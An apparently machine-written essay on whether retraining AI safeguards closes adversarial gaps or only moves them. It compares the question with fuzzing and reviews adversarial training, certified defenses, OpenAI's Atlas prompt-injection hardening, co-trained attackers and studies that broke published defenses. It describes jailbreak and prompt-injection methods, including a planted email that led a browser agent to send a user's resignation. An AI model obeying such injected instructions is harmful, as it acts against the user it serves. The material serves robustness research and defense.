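# Retrainable AI defenses and fixed fuzzing targets: does retraining close gaps or move them?

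## Fixed programs, retrainable safeguards and what counts as closing a gap

Fuzzing tests software by running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and recording the ones that make it crash or misbehave. Miller and colleagues introduced the term in 1990, after line noise on remote logins had crashed some programs. They fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities, and 25 to 33 percent of the programs they tested crashed or hung, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025). Fuzzing has since become routine, and by March 2025 OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for open-source software, was fuzzing more than 1,000 projects.

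AI developers also rely on learned safeguards, which are defenses whose behavior comes from training instead of written rules. Examples include a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests and a separate classifier that screens the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Attackers use automated search against these safeguards too, looking for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In fuzzing, blind search finds flaws in programs that skilled engineers wrote and reviewed. A quick inference is that optimization, which uses feedback to improve its guesses, will also find flaws in AI safeguards.

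The way the attacks work lends the comparison some support. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes fuzzing as one of the exceptional cases in security where a fairly simple search works, and argues that new attacks elsewhere come mainly from human ingenuity. Yet one of the paper's own attacks on language models closely resembles fuzzing. It uses a genetic algorithm to vary candidate prompts, with a language model suggesting the mutations. Fuzzing, however, operates on a far larger scale. OSS-Fuzz was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day when *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) described it. GCG, a gradient-guided attack that *The Attacker Moves Second* cites as an example of slow, compute-intensive search, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, on a single 20-token string.

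A more basic objection is that the programs did not change. A fuzzer searches one version of a program for hours or weeks without anyone repairing it, whereas the developer of a safeguard can collect the attacks that worked, train on them and deploy a new model. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) objects that robustness research in general "considers the defended model fixed after deployment" and offers no guidance on what to do once an attacker has succeeded. It proposes a different goal, resilience, under which a defense should withstand the attacks it has already met and allow quick updates against new ones.

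The objection needs narrowing. Each checkpoint, meaning one saved version of the model's weights, is as fixed a target as any compiled program until the developer deploys the next one, and developers also patch programs. The two cases differ in how the repair works. A patch usually changes a few lines of code, while retraining adjusts weights that the model uses on every input, so it can improve or worsen the response to inputs that nobody has ever tried.

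### What stays fixed during a fuzzing campaign

The simplest fuzzers send random variations of sample inputs and watch for crashes, but they get stuck easily. Ichikawa gives the example of a function that takes one branch only if a 32-bit number equals a particular value, which a random guess has a 1 in 2³² chance of matching (about one in 4.3 billion). Coverage-guided fuzzing, now the dominant form, instruments the program to record which code each run reaches and uses that record to choose which inputs to vary further. An exact match like Ichikawa's is still hard to find, but the fuzzer can get through a series of looser conditions one at a time, because it keeps the input that passed the last condition and varies it to try to pass the next.

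AFL, a widely used fuzzer of this type, runs the following loop:

1. It picks a seed, which is a sample input from a pool that the tester supplied, and decides how many variations of it to try. Running time and code coverage both affect that number.
2. It mutates the seed, for instance by overwriting a block of bytes or by inserting a block from another seed.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input.
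4. If the program crashes, it saves the input. In *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) such a crash counts only as a potential bug until a person has inspected it.
5. If the program does not crash but the input reached new code, the input joins the pool of seeds. Then the loop starts over, until time runs out.

Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define a fuzz campaign as one execution of a fuzzer on one program under one security policy. A "bug oracle", often just a check for crashes, determines whether a run violates the policy. During a campaign, the pool of seeds grows and the fuzzer shifts its effort among them, but the program build and the policy stay the same. Some fuzzers restore a saved snapshot of the running system after each test. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends executing every test on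 the exact same state, since otherwise the outcome can depend on what ran before.

Because the program stays fixed, a tester can estimate how much of its behavior remains unseen. In *STADS*, Böhme does this by treating a program's behaviors as an ecologist treats species in a forest. His model assumes that the chance of triggering each behavior does not change substantially during the fuzzing campaign. If *U* is the probability that the next input reveals a new behavior, the tester can expect to need 1/*U* inputs for the next discovery. A simple estimate of *U* is the number of behaviors seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far.

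Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had seen 447 execution paths exactly once, which implied that it would need about 142,000 more inputs to find a new path. After 24 hours that figure had risen about ninefold, to 1.3 million. The program had not changed, but AFL had already found the easy paths. Over the whole week it generated 973 million inputs and found no crash. This does not prove that the library has no flaws because, as Böhme writes in a paraphrase of Dijkstra, fuzzing can show the presence of vulnerabilities but not their absence.

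The assumption of constant chances does not fully hold for AFL, which is designed to search more often near its latest finds. Böhme argues that this bias fades as a campaign goes on. Retraining is a bigger problem for the estimate because a new checkpoint has its own probabilities, so a week of failed attacks on the old checkpoint gives no statistical assurance about the new one.

### Training on attacks

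The standard method for hardening a model is adversarial training: the developer builds inputs that make the model fail, labels them with the correct response and trains on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express it as a contest between two optimizers. In slightly adapted notation,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

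In the formula, *x* is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and *y* is the correct answer for it. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from the set of allowed changes Δ. The model *f* has weights θ, and the loss *L* grows as the model's output on the altered input gets further from *y*. The inner "max" is the attack, which finds the allowed change that produces the highest loss. The symbol 𝔼 averages that highest loss over examples drawn from the data distribution *D*. The outer "min" is the training, in which the developer looks for the weights that keep the average as low as possible.

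For images, Δ commonly limits how much each pixel may change. Text has no such natural measure of change. A jailbreak may completely rewrite a request, as long as the request is still for the same forbidden thing, so for a chatbot *x* + δ loosely stands for any such rewrite and *y* for a refusal.

If training drives the loss close to zero for every change in Δ, no allowed attack can fool the model. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only changes in Δ and requires solving the inner problem exactly, which nobody can do for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst case with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed set if a step leaves it. They restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that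 other gradient-based attacks would do little better. This is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but the team acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could exist.

"Training on attacks" can also mean something weaker, where a developer gathers a fixed list of attacks and trains the model until it handles all of them. This removes the inner "max" from the formula, because the attacks stay the same as the weights change, even when they are no longer the best choice against the current weights. In adversarial training proper, the developer attacks the current weights, trains on the result, and attacks the new weights, repeating this cycle within a single training run. Nasr and colleagues argue that only this second procedure has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack generated in the training loop.

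One published comparison supports the same conclusion. In cascade adversarial training, developers attack a first model, store the successful inputs and use them to train a second. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) report that the second model's accuracy under attack was 16 percent, compared with more than 70 percent for the method of Mądry and colleagues at the same limit on pixel changes. The second model also trained on quick one-step attacks, so the use of stored inputs may not be the only reason for the difference. A company that retrains its chatbot on last month's jailbreaks works somewhere between the two procedures, because it repeats the cycle of attack and retraining, but only once per release.

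### Three things retraining can do to the exploitable set

To say what a round of retraining achieved, we need to compare the exploitable set before and after it. The exploitable set is all the inputs within the threat model that make the target fail. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) regard the threat model as part of the defense, because nobody can test the defender's claim without one.

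A program failure is often a crash, but with safeguards someone has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Automated judges are also models that an attack can fool, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. A chatbot may also refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, so the evaluator has to decide how often an attack must work to count as a success. When Athalye and colleagues attacked defenses that add randomness to an image classifier, they also reported results under a strict rule that counted an attack only if it worked ten times out of ten.

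Write *S*₀ for the exploitable set of the old checkpoint and *S*₁ for that of the new one. Retraining removes some inputs from the set and may add others, so

|*S*₁| = |*S*₀| − removed + opened.

Retraining closes gaps if it removes many more inputs that defeat the safeguard than it introduces, including some that no attacker had yet found, and it moves gaps if it introduces roughly as many as it removes. New gaps do occur. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls them "robustness negative flips". An updated model can have better robust accuracy overall and still fail under attack on particular examples where the old model had held. Retraining can also close gaps by making a model useless, since a chatbot that refuses every request has no jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report performance on ordinary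 inputs alongside performance under attack.

Counting the inputs that break a defense is a poor measure for text, because adding a comma to a jailbreak yields another jailbreak. A better measure is how often an attacker's search finds such an input. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, she needs 1/*p* tries on average, the same arithmetic as in Böhme's estimate for the next discovery. Retraining makes attacks harder if it lowers *p* for the searches that attackers can run, regardless of how many such inputs remain. A search can have a high *p* even when these inputs are rare. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure, but an adversary who optimizes may find it directly.

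Researchers disagree about whether making attacks slower or more expensive counts as security. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes one second on one defense and ten seconds on another, equally robust one, robustness "has not increased". Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of defenses that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors, though they accept that much real security depends on some computations being impractical to carry out. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since a researcher who wants to know whether a successful attack exists can ignore how much time and computation it takes, but a company whose attackers have limited time and money has to take that into account.

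### Replay, re-optimization and new-method tests

Nobody can list the exploitable set of a large model, so evaluators have to infer the change from attacks, and the result depends heavily on which attacks they run. A static attack is prepared in advance and replayed without regard to the defense. An adaptive attack targets the particular defense in place. Athalye and colleagues add a condition that matters for retraining: if the developer modifies a defense after an evaluation, an attack is adaptive only if it takes account of the new version.

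In a replay test, the evaluator runs the old attacks against the retrained model. A failure is informative because it shows that the model has not learned to resist even the attacks in its own training data. A pass means very little, because the old attacks are now static and the developer has trained the model on them.

In a re-optimization test, the evaluator runs the same attack method afresh against the new checkpoint and compares its success rate and the effort it took with those of the first round. If the method works as well as before, retraining has only moved the gaps, at least those the method can find. If it now fails, the set of successful inputs may have shrunk, or retraining may have only disabled the method. The best-known example of the latter is gradient masking, in which a defense distorts the gradients that guide the attack. Carlini and colleagues stress that this makes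 the attack fail without necessarily shrinking the set of successful inputs.

For that reason they advise against testing only with attacks that the developer used in training. In a new-method test, the evaluator follows this advice by attacking the retrained model with a method not used in the retraining. Such a test can reveal weaknesses that the training attack misses, as it did for thermometer encoding, a defense that recodes the pixels of an image before classification. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy against the attack they had trained on. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then wrote a different attack that reduced accuracy to 30 percent, below the roughly 50 percent that adversarial training retained without the encoding.

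The new-method test is also the hardest to do well, because its result depends on how good the new method is. A failed attack may reflect a weak attacker as much as a strong model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defense. This also weakens the inference from fuzzing, since a search that experts must redesign for every target is hardly blind.

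### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a safeguard has only 10,000 possible inputs, and 100 of them succeed as attacks. An attacker who draws inputs at random, with repetition allowed, needs 100 tries on average to succeed. The developer has found 20 of the 100 and is considering two ways of retraining. Retraining A would block only those 20 and make 15 other inputs succeed as attacks. Retraining B would block the same 20 and another 60 that nobody had found, and make 5 other inputs succeed.

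| | Before | Retraining A | Retraining B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks removed | – | 20 | 20 |
| Unseen attacks removed | – | 0 | 60 |
| New attacks opened | – | 15 | 5 |
| Successful inputs left | 100 | 95 | 25 |
| Average tries to first success | 100 | about 105 | 400 |
| Known attacks that still work | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Chance that 100 fresh draws all fail | 37% | 38% | 78% |

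Both models pass the replay test. A developer who ran only that test could truthfully report that every known attack now fails, but couldn't tell a model that takes four times as many attempts to break from one that has barely changed. Fresh random draws, the re-optimization test for this attacker, separate the two if there are enough of them. In 1,000 draws, the evaluator can expect about 9.5 successes against A and 2.5 against B. With only 100 draws, there is a 38 percent chance that none succeeds against A.

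If the attacker draws at random from all 10,000 inputs, the number of tries she needs depends only on how many successful inputs remain. She needs fewer if she knows where they are concentrated. Suppose that 80 of the original 100 lie among 1,000 inputs of a recognizable kind. If she draws only from that group, she succeeds after 12.5 tries on average. Now suppose a third retraining, C, moves those 80 into a different group of 1,000 inputs and leaves the other 20 where they were, outside both groups. The total is still 100, but her old method no longer succeeds at all, and an evaluator who reran it would record a perfect defense. If she goes back to drawing from all 10,000 inputs, she needs 100 tries per success on average, eight times as many as before the retraining. Once she learns where the new group is, she again needs only 12.5.

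## The case that retraining closes gaps

In the example above, Retraining B removed 60 successful attacks that nobody had found. People who think that retraining closes gaps expect real retraining to work similarly, because a model that learns to resist one attack may also resist similar ones. The developer can then attack the new model, train on the attacks that still succeed, and repeat, and each round should leave fewer to find. If so, we can infer little from the success of fuzzing about a model that has gone through many such rounds.

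Retraining closes gaps only if the developer's own search finds failures like the ones attackers would find, and if training on those failures protects against inputs that were not in the training data. Image classifiers provide the longest record on both conditions.

### Image classifiers trained on fresh attacks

Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their attacker could change each color value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 8, a bound written as 8/255. They trained the network against an attack that took seven gradient steps, then tested it with a new 20-step attack on images it had not been trained on. The network classified 45.8 percent of the attacked images correctly. Without an attack, it classified 87.3 percent correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design after ordinary training.

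The adversarially trained network scored 45.8 percent, while a network without adversarial training gets almost nothing right under such attacks. The score comes from a re-optimization test on new images, so the training protected against some attacks that it never included. When the team gave the attack a different loss function to maximize, accuracy was about the same, at 46.8 percent. This was only a mild new-method test, because the search still followed gradients.

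The result depended on training against a strong attack. A network trained against a quick one-step attack learned to handle the narrow set of images that attack produces, but showed no robustness against the multi-step version. The result also depended on network size, because small networks trained against the strong attack ended up giving the same answer for every image.

Attackers have since had years to improve on these results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests each defense with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack and lowers the score if anyone finds a stronger attack. It lists the method of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04 percent robust accuracy (accuracy under attack), less than two points below the team's own figure. The two networks may not be identical, since their accuracy on ordinary images differs slightly. Many other defenses did far worse. Athalye and colleagues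 broke most of those they examined in 2018, and three that appeared in 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracy below 0.3 percent on RobustBench.

Adversarial training has also improved. A network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) led the leaderboard in April 2026, with 73.71 percent robust accuracy at the same 8/255 bound.

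| Network on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with an add-on | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Between the second row and the third, the share of test images the network misclassifies under attack fell from 56 to 26 percent. The networks misclassify some of those images even without an attack. Among the images each network classifies correctly without an attack, attacks succeed on about half for the older network and about a fifth for the newer one.

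The add-on in the last row modifies the network's activation functions after training. It seems to gain 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it pushed the score slightly below that of the network without it. The same happened with two other leading networks given the add-on. By contrast, the leading network on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, gets its robustness from adversarial training. A new attack method that appeared a year after that network lowered its RobustBench score from 42.67 to 42.66 percent. In these cases, robustness from training on fresh attacks held up against new methods, but the extra robustness from the add-on did not.

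This is good evidence that training can close gaps within a stated threat model, but weaker evidence that a company can close them by retraining a deployed model from one release to the next. Bartoldson and colleagues got their gain from a single, very large training run that used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They attacked the current weights throughout the run, not just once per release.

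Even for images, scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gaps. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 percent. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what they used. They also showed attacked images to a small number of people and estimated that humans would get about 10 percent wrong, because the attacks had made the original labels a poor fit. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the test, which still counts the original labels as correct.

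The protection also depends on the limit set on attacks during training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks went slightly beyond that limit.

Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 bound with ordinarily trained networks. On average, the robust networks scored 12 points lower than the best ordinary network and 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a related design. The ten most robust scored just under 6 points lower than the best ordinary network. A classifier with a loss of that size is still useful, so these networks did not become robust merely by classifying ordinary images badly.

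### Proof within a radius

A better attack could lower all of these scores. Certified defenses avoid this problem for some inputs by proving that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for any image classifier, however large.

Randomized smoothing takes an existing classifier and adds random noise to the input many times. The smoothed classifier then returns whichever answer comes up most often. Suppose that the top answer has a probability of at least *p*<sub>A</sub> under this noise and that every other answer has a probability of at most *p*<sub>B</sub>. Then no change to the image shorter than *R* can alter the smoothed answer, where

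$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to individual color values, which are scaled from 0–255 to 0–1. With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16.

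The proof works because the attacker can move the image but cannot remove the noise. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps with the old one. If the classifier gave the answer "cat" on 99 percent of the old cloud, it must also give it on much of the new one. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible classifier that fits the known probabilities. For two classes, its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change, and the probability of "cat" falls to

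$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 91 percent of the noisy copies, and a change of length 1 leaves it with at least 63 percent. Only at 1.16 can its share fall to half. A new-method test is unnecessary inside this radius, since the result applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

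The radii are small, however. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12 percent at a radius of 3. Accuracy on ordinary images was 67 and 44 percent respectively, because heavier noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Changing every color value in a 224-by-224 image by 8 would produce a change of length about 12, far outside all of these radii.

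The certificate leaves out several other things:

- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is no help if the answer was wrong to begin with.
- Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates them from random samples. The guarantee then holds with high probability, which more sampling can raise, but not with certainty.
- It covers only changes measured by Euclidean length. An attacker who rotates the image or puts a new object in the scene may make a much longer change that a person would easily see through.

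The last point is decisive for text, which has no natural measure of change. Smoothing also wraps an existing classifier, so it shows that a defender can close a gap, but not that a round of retraining will close it.

Training can make some networks' robustness provable. RobustBench lists one with a provable accuracy of 32.24 percent at the 8/255 bound and an accuracy of 32.64 percent under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the network classifies only 44.73 percent of ordinary images correctly, less than half the rate of the leading adversarially trained network, and almost nobody would deploy it.

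### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

No comparable proof exists for chatbots and agents, so their developers rely on finding failures and training on them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent can read webpages, click and type for a user. The training aims to protect it from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage, email or document that the agent reads. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

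The loop runs as follows:

1. A language model that OpenAI trained as an attacker proposes an injection with a particular aim, such as making the agent send an email or a bank transfer.
2. A simulator runs the agent as though it had come across the injection. It returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the trace to revise its injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before it commits to a final version. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success, makes the attacker better at this over many attempts.
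4. OpenAI trains updated agents against its best attacker and gives priority to the attacks that currently work. The agent learns to ignore the injected instructions and carry on with the user's task.
5. OpenAI deploys the result as a new checkpoint and continues the search against it. The traces also help its staff to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

The first three steps resemble coverage-guided fuzzing, with the reasoning trace in place of the coverage record. With either one, the searcher can see how far an attempt got, which is far more useful than knowing only whether it passed or failed. Steps 4 and 5 differ from fuzzing because the target changes.

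OpenAI claims three advantages over outside attackers: it has inside access, including to reasoning traces hidden from users; it understands its own defenses in detail; and it can spend more computing power on the search. These are real advantages for finding failures. The company reports that its attacker produced strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign (in which people try to break the system on its behalf) or in outside reports. This suggests that the loop can find attacks before outsiders do.

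Training on those attacks may not remove most of the others. Outsiders need only one attack that works, and they may try kinds of attack that the internal attacker misses. To address this, OpenAI copies techniques it sees in real attacks and feeds them into the loop, but by then someone has already used them.

The post announces that OpenAI had shipped an adversarially trained checkpoint to all Atlas users, but it gives no attack success rates from before and after the training. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the update was closer to Retraining A, which barely changed the number of successful attacks, or to Retraining B. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

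Some outside experts doubt that the loop addresses the main problem. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who said that such red-teaming can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wants much clearer limits on what these agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. His objection is reasonable because a browser agent reads trusted and untrusted text through the same model, and training can only make it better at telling them apart. It does not refute the narrower claim that each round leaves fewer successful attacks, which we need measurements to settle.

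### Training attacker and defender together

OpenAI has since moved closer to the procedure that worked for images. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that trains at the same time as the models it attacks. In each round, the system picks a task, one of several defenders and a place for the injection, such as a single search result. The attacker can test drafts on that defender before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if the defender fails, and nothing if its attack breaks the rules about what a realistic attacker could change. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task, so it cannot win by refusing to do anything.

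Wallace and colleagues chose this design partly because models overfit to fixed collections of attacks. An attacker that faces only one defender can also overfit by learning that model's quirks, so GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defenders. OpenAI used about as much computing power as in some of its largest reinforcement learning runs.

GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition it succeeded more often than human red-teamers had. This supports the first condition, that a developer's search can match or exceed what outsiders find, but it casts some doubt on the second. OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, yet GPT-Red still reliably broke the models up to GPT-5.5, so several rounds of retraining had left many weaknesses that a stronger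 search could find.

The next model, GPT-5.6, was trained on attacks from GPT-Red itself. OpenAI calls it its most robust model against prompt injection so far and reports strong results across its own evaluations, including some kinds of test that were not part of the training. But Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They expect each stronger defender to force the next attacker to improve, which would then provide better training data. If they are right, the loop will keep finding new failures for some time, and this would not by itself show that retraining has failed. The effort each new attacker needs is a better measure of progress.

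Smaller experiments allow a cleaner comparison between training on fresh attacks and training against a fixed attacker. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one language model played both attacker and defender and improved at both. Its safety robustness was 17.33 percent better than that of a model trained only as a defender against a static attacker, and it also did better on a test of general helpfulness. The evaluation included new attack methods that were not used in training. More varied attacks may be part of the reason for the improvement. When only the attacker trained, its attacks collapsed into a few tight clusters, but they stayed much more diverse when the defender kept changing too.

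Co-training can also fail if the defender becomes too strong early on, because the attacker then rarely succeeds and has little to learn from. The attack success rate is low, but only because the attacker is weak. A falling success rate during co-training is therefore little evidence of a strong defense until the defender is tested against a strong outside attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses the early imbalance by training the attacker on a graded series of tasks before co-training begins, and it adds other measures to keep the defender useful on ordinary requests.

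### How retrained models do against new searches

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the success rates developers report for prompt injection had fallen slightly from one major model to the next. Attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

More recent tests show a large difference between replayed and adapted attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. The attacker started with a prepared injection for each task and could then revise it, for up to 64 attempts in all. The prepared injections worked on at most 4 percent of tasks against any agent. The table gives the results for four of the agents.

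| Model | Prepared injection | After adaptation | Adapted, if the aim was to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

GPT-5.5 is the most instructive case because its training included attacks from precursors of GPT-Red. Prepared injections succeeded less often against it than against any of the other three, but an attacker who could adapt still succeeded on almost two thirds of the tasks.

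The table also gives some support to the view that gaps can close. Adaptation was far less effective against Sonnet 5 than against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some robustness to adaptive attacks is achievable, though it varies widely between models. Sonnet 5 also resisted more than 90 percent of the attacks in the last column, which tried to make the agent change something in an application rather than alter its answer. These attacks are often the ones that would do the most damage. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining, because the models differ in many other ways.

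*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that even the most robust model it covers, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted only 66 percent of attacks when the attacker could use the full query budget.

To isolate the effect of retraining, an evaluator has to attack two versions of the same model with equal effort. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this by using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of a model, one without the defense and others with it. Each attacker got eight attempts on each of 108 new test cases, or 864 in all. The evaluation also tested the attackers on 100 cases from their own training, where they should be strongest.

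For Atlas, the equivalent would be to train two new attackers with the same computing budget, one against the checkpoint from before the December update and one against the checkpoint from after it. If the second attacker succeeded much less often, and the agent still did its ordinary work, retraining would have passed the re-optimization test. OpenAI would then need to find a similar gain when both checkpoints were attacked by human red-teamers, or by an automated attacker whose methods weren't used in the training.

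## The case that retraining only moves gaps

The opposite view is that a model trained on attacks learns to resist those and similar attacks but remains about as easy to beat in some other way. If so, real retraining is closer to Retraining C in the worked example, which moved most of the successful inputs to a region the old attack did not search. Supporters of this view cite a series of studies in which researchers broke almost every defense they examined. They also argue from theory that protection in one place might leave a weakness in another, or even create one.

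### Broken defenses from 2017 to 2025

By 2017, most attempts to make image classifiers label attacked images correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect such images and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The weakest did not know a detector existed, the second knew how the developer had trained it, and the strongest also had its weights. Six methods did much worse than their developers had believed even against the weakest attacker, and the strongest evaded all ten.

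An ordinary attack looks for a small change that makes the classifier wrong. Carlini and Wagner made the detector part of the goal, so they searched for a small change that fooled both. How they wrote the goal mattered a great deal. One detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Their first attack on it failed because the detector still caught 60 percent of the attacked images, but after they rewrote the goal, the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. They considered this detector the only defense they had not completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 the attack needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them.

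Two of the detection methods amount to one round of retraining. The developer attacks a first model, stores the attacked images, and trains a second model or a separate detector to recognize them. Carlini and Wagner made new attacks against the unprotected model on MNIST's handwritten digits, and both detectors caught about 98 percent of them. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the protected system, it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only slightly more than 10 percent larger than before. An attacker without the detector's weights could train a substitute, attack that, and still succeed 98 percent of the time.

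Some detectors relied on accidental features of the test data. One seemed to work on MNIST because the borders of those images are almost always pure black, and the standard attack left faint marks there. That difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

A year later, many defenses appeared to withstand attacks that follow gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them appeared strong because they hid the gradient from the attacker. Some included a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others added randomness, or passed the image through so many steps that the gradient became too small or too large to use. The researchers replaced steps like rounding with smooth approximations when they computed the gradient, averaged over the randomness, and reformulated the problem to avoid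 the long computations. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

One of these defenses randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers reported 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack and thought an attack covering many more of the random choices would be computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over those choices reduced accuracy to zero. The two defenses that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and the attackers could not push either below its claimed accuracy.

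The study also lists warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. For example, an attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without it. Yet in its developers' own tests, thermometer encoding kept 80 percent accuracy against a full-access attack and only 67 percent against images made to fool a different model, which suggested that the full-access attack was the weaker test.

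By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defenses with adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defenses they examined, using only well-known techniques. Some developers had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defense but did not fit the new one. Others had given the attack such a complicated goal that the search could reach it without fooling the model, or could not reach it at all. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were usually simpler. They targeted the most important component of the defense, or altered an image until the network's internal representation of it matched that of an ordinary image from another class.

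Four of the thirteen defenses had also been tested with AutoAttack, the automated set of attacks that RobustBench uses. AutoAttack only partly broke two of them, while hand-designed attacks broke both completely. A RobustBench score is therefore best read as an upper limit on robustness, particularly for an unusual defense.

Nasr and colleagues brought this approach to language models in October 2025, testing twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. One attack used reinforcement learning to train a language model that wrote prompts and used the defended system's responses to revise them. The model had 32 sessions of five tries for each test case, and it also received the methods section of the paper describing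 the defense. Another attack, a genetic search, had up to 800 queries per case. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the genetic search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Three of the twelve defenses had trained a model on attack examples, which their developers produced with a mixture of fixed rules and optimization:

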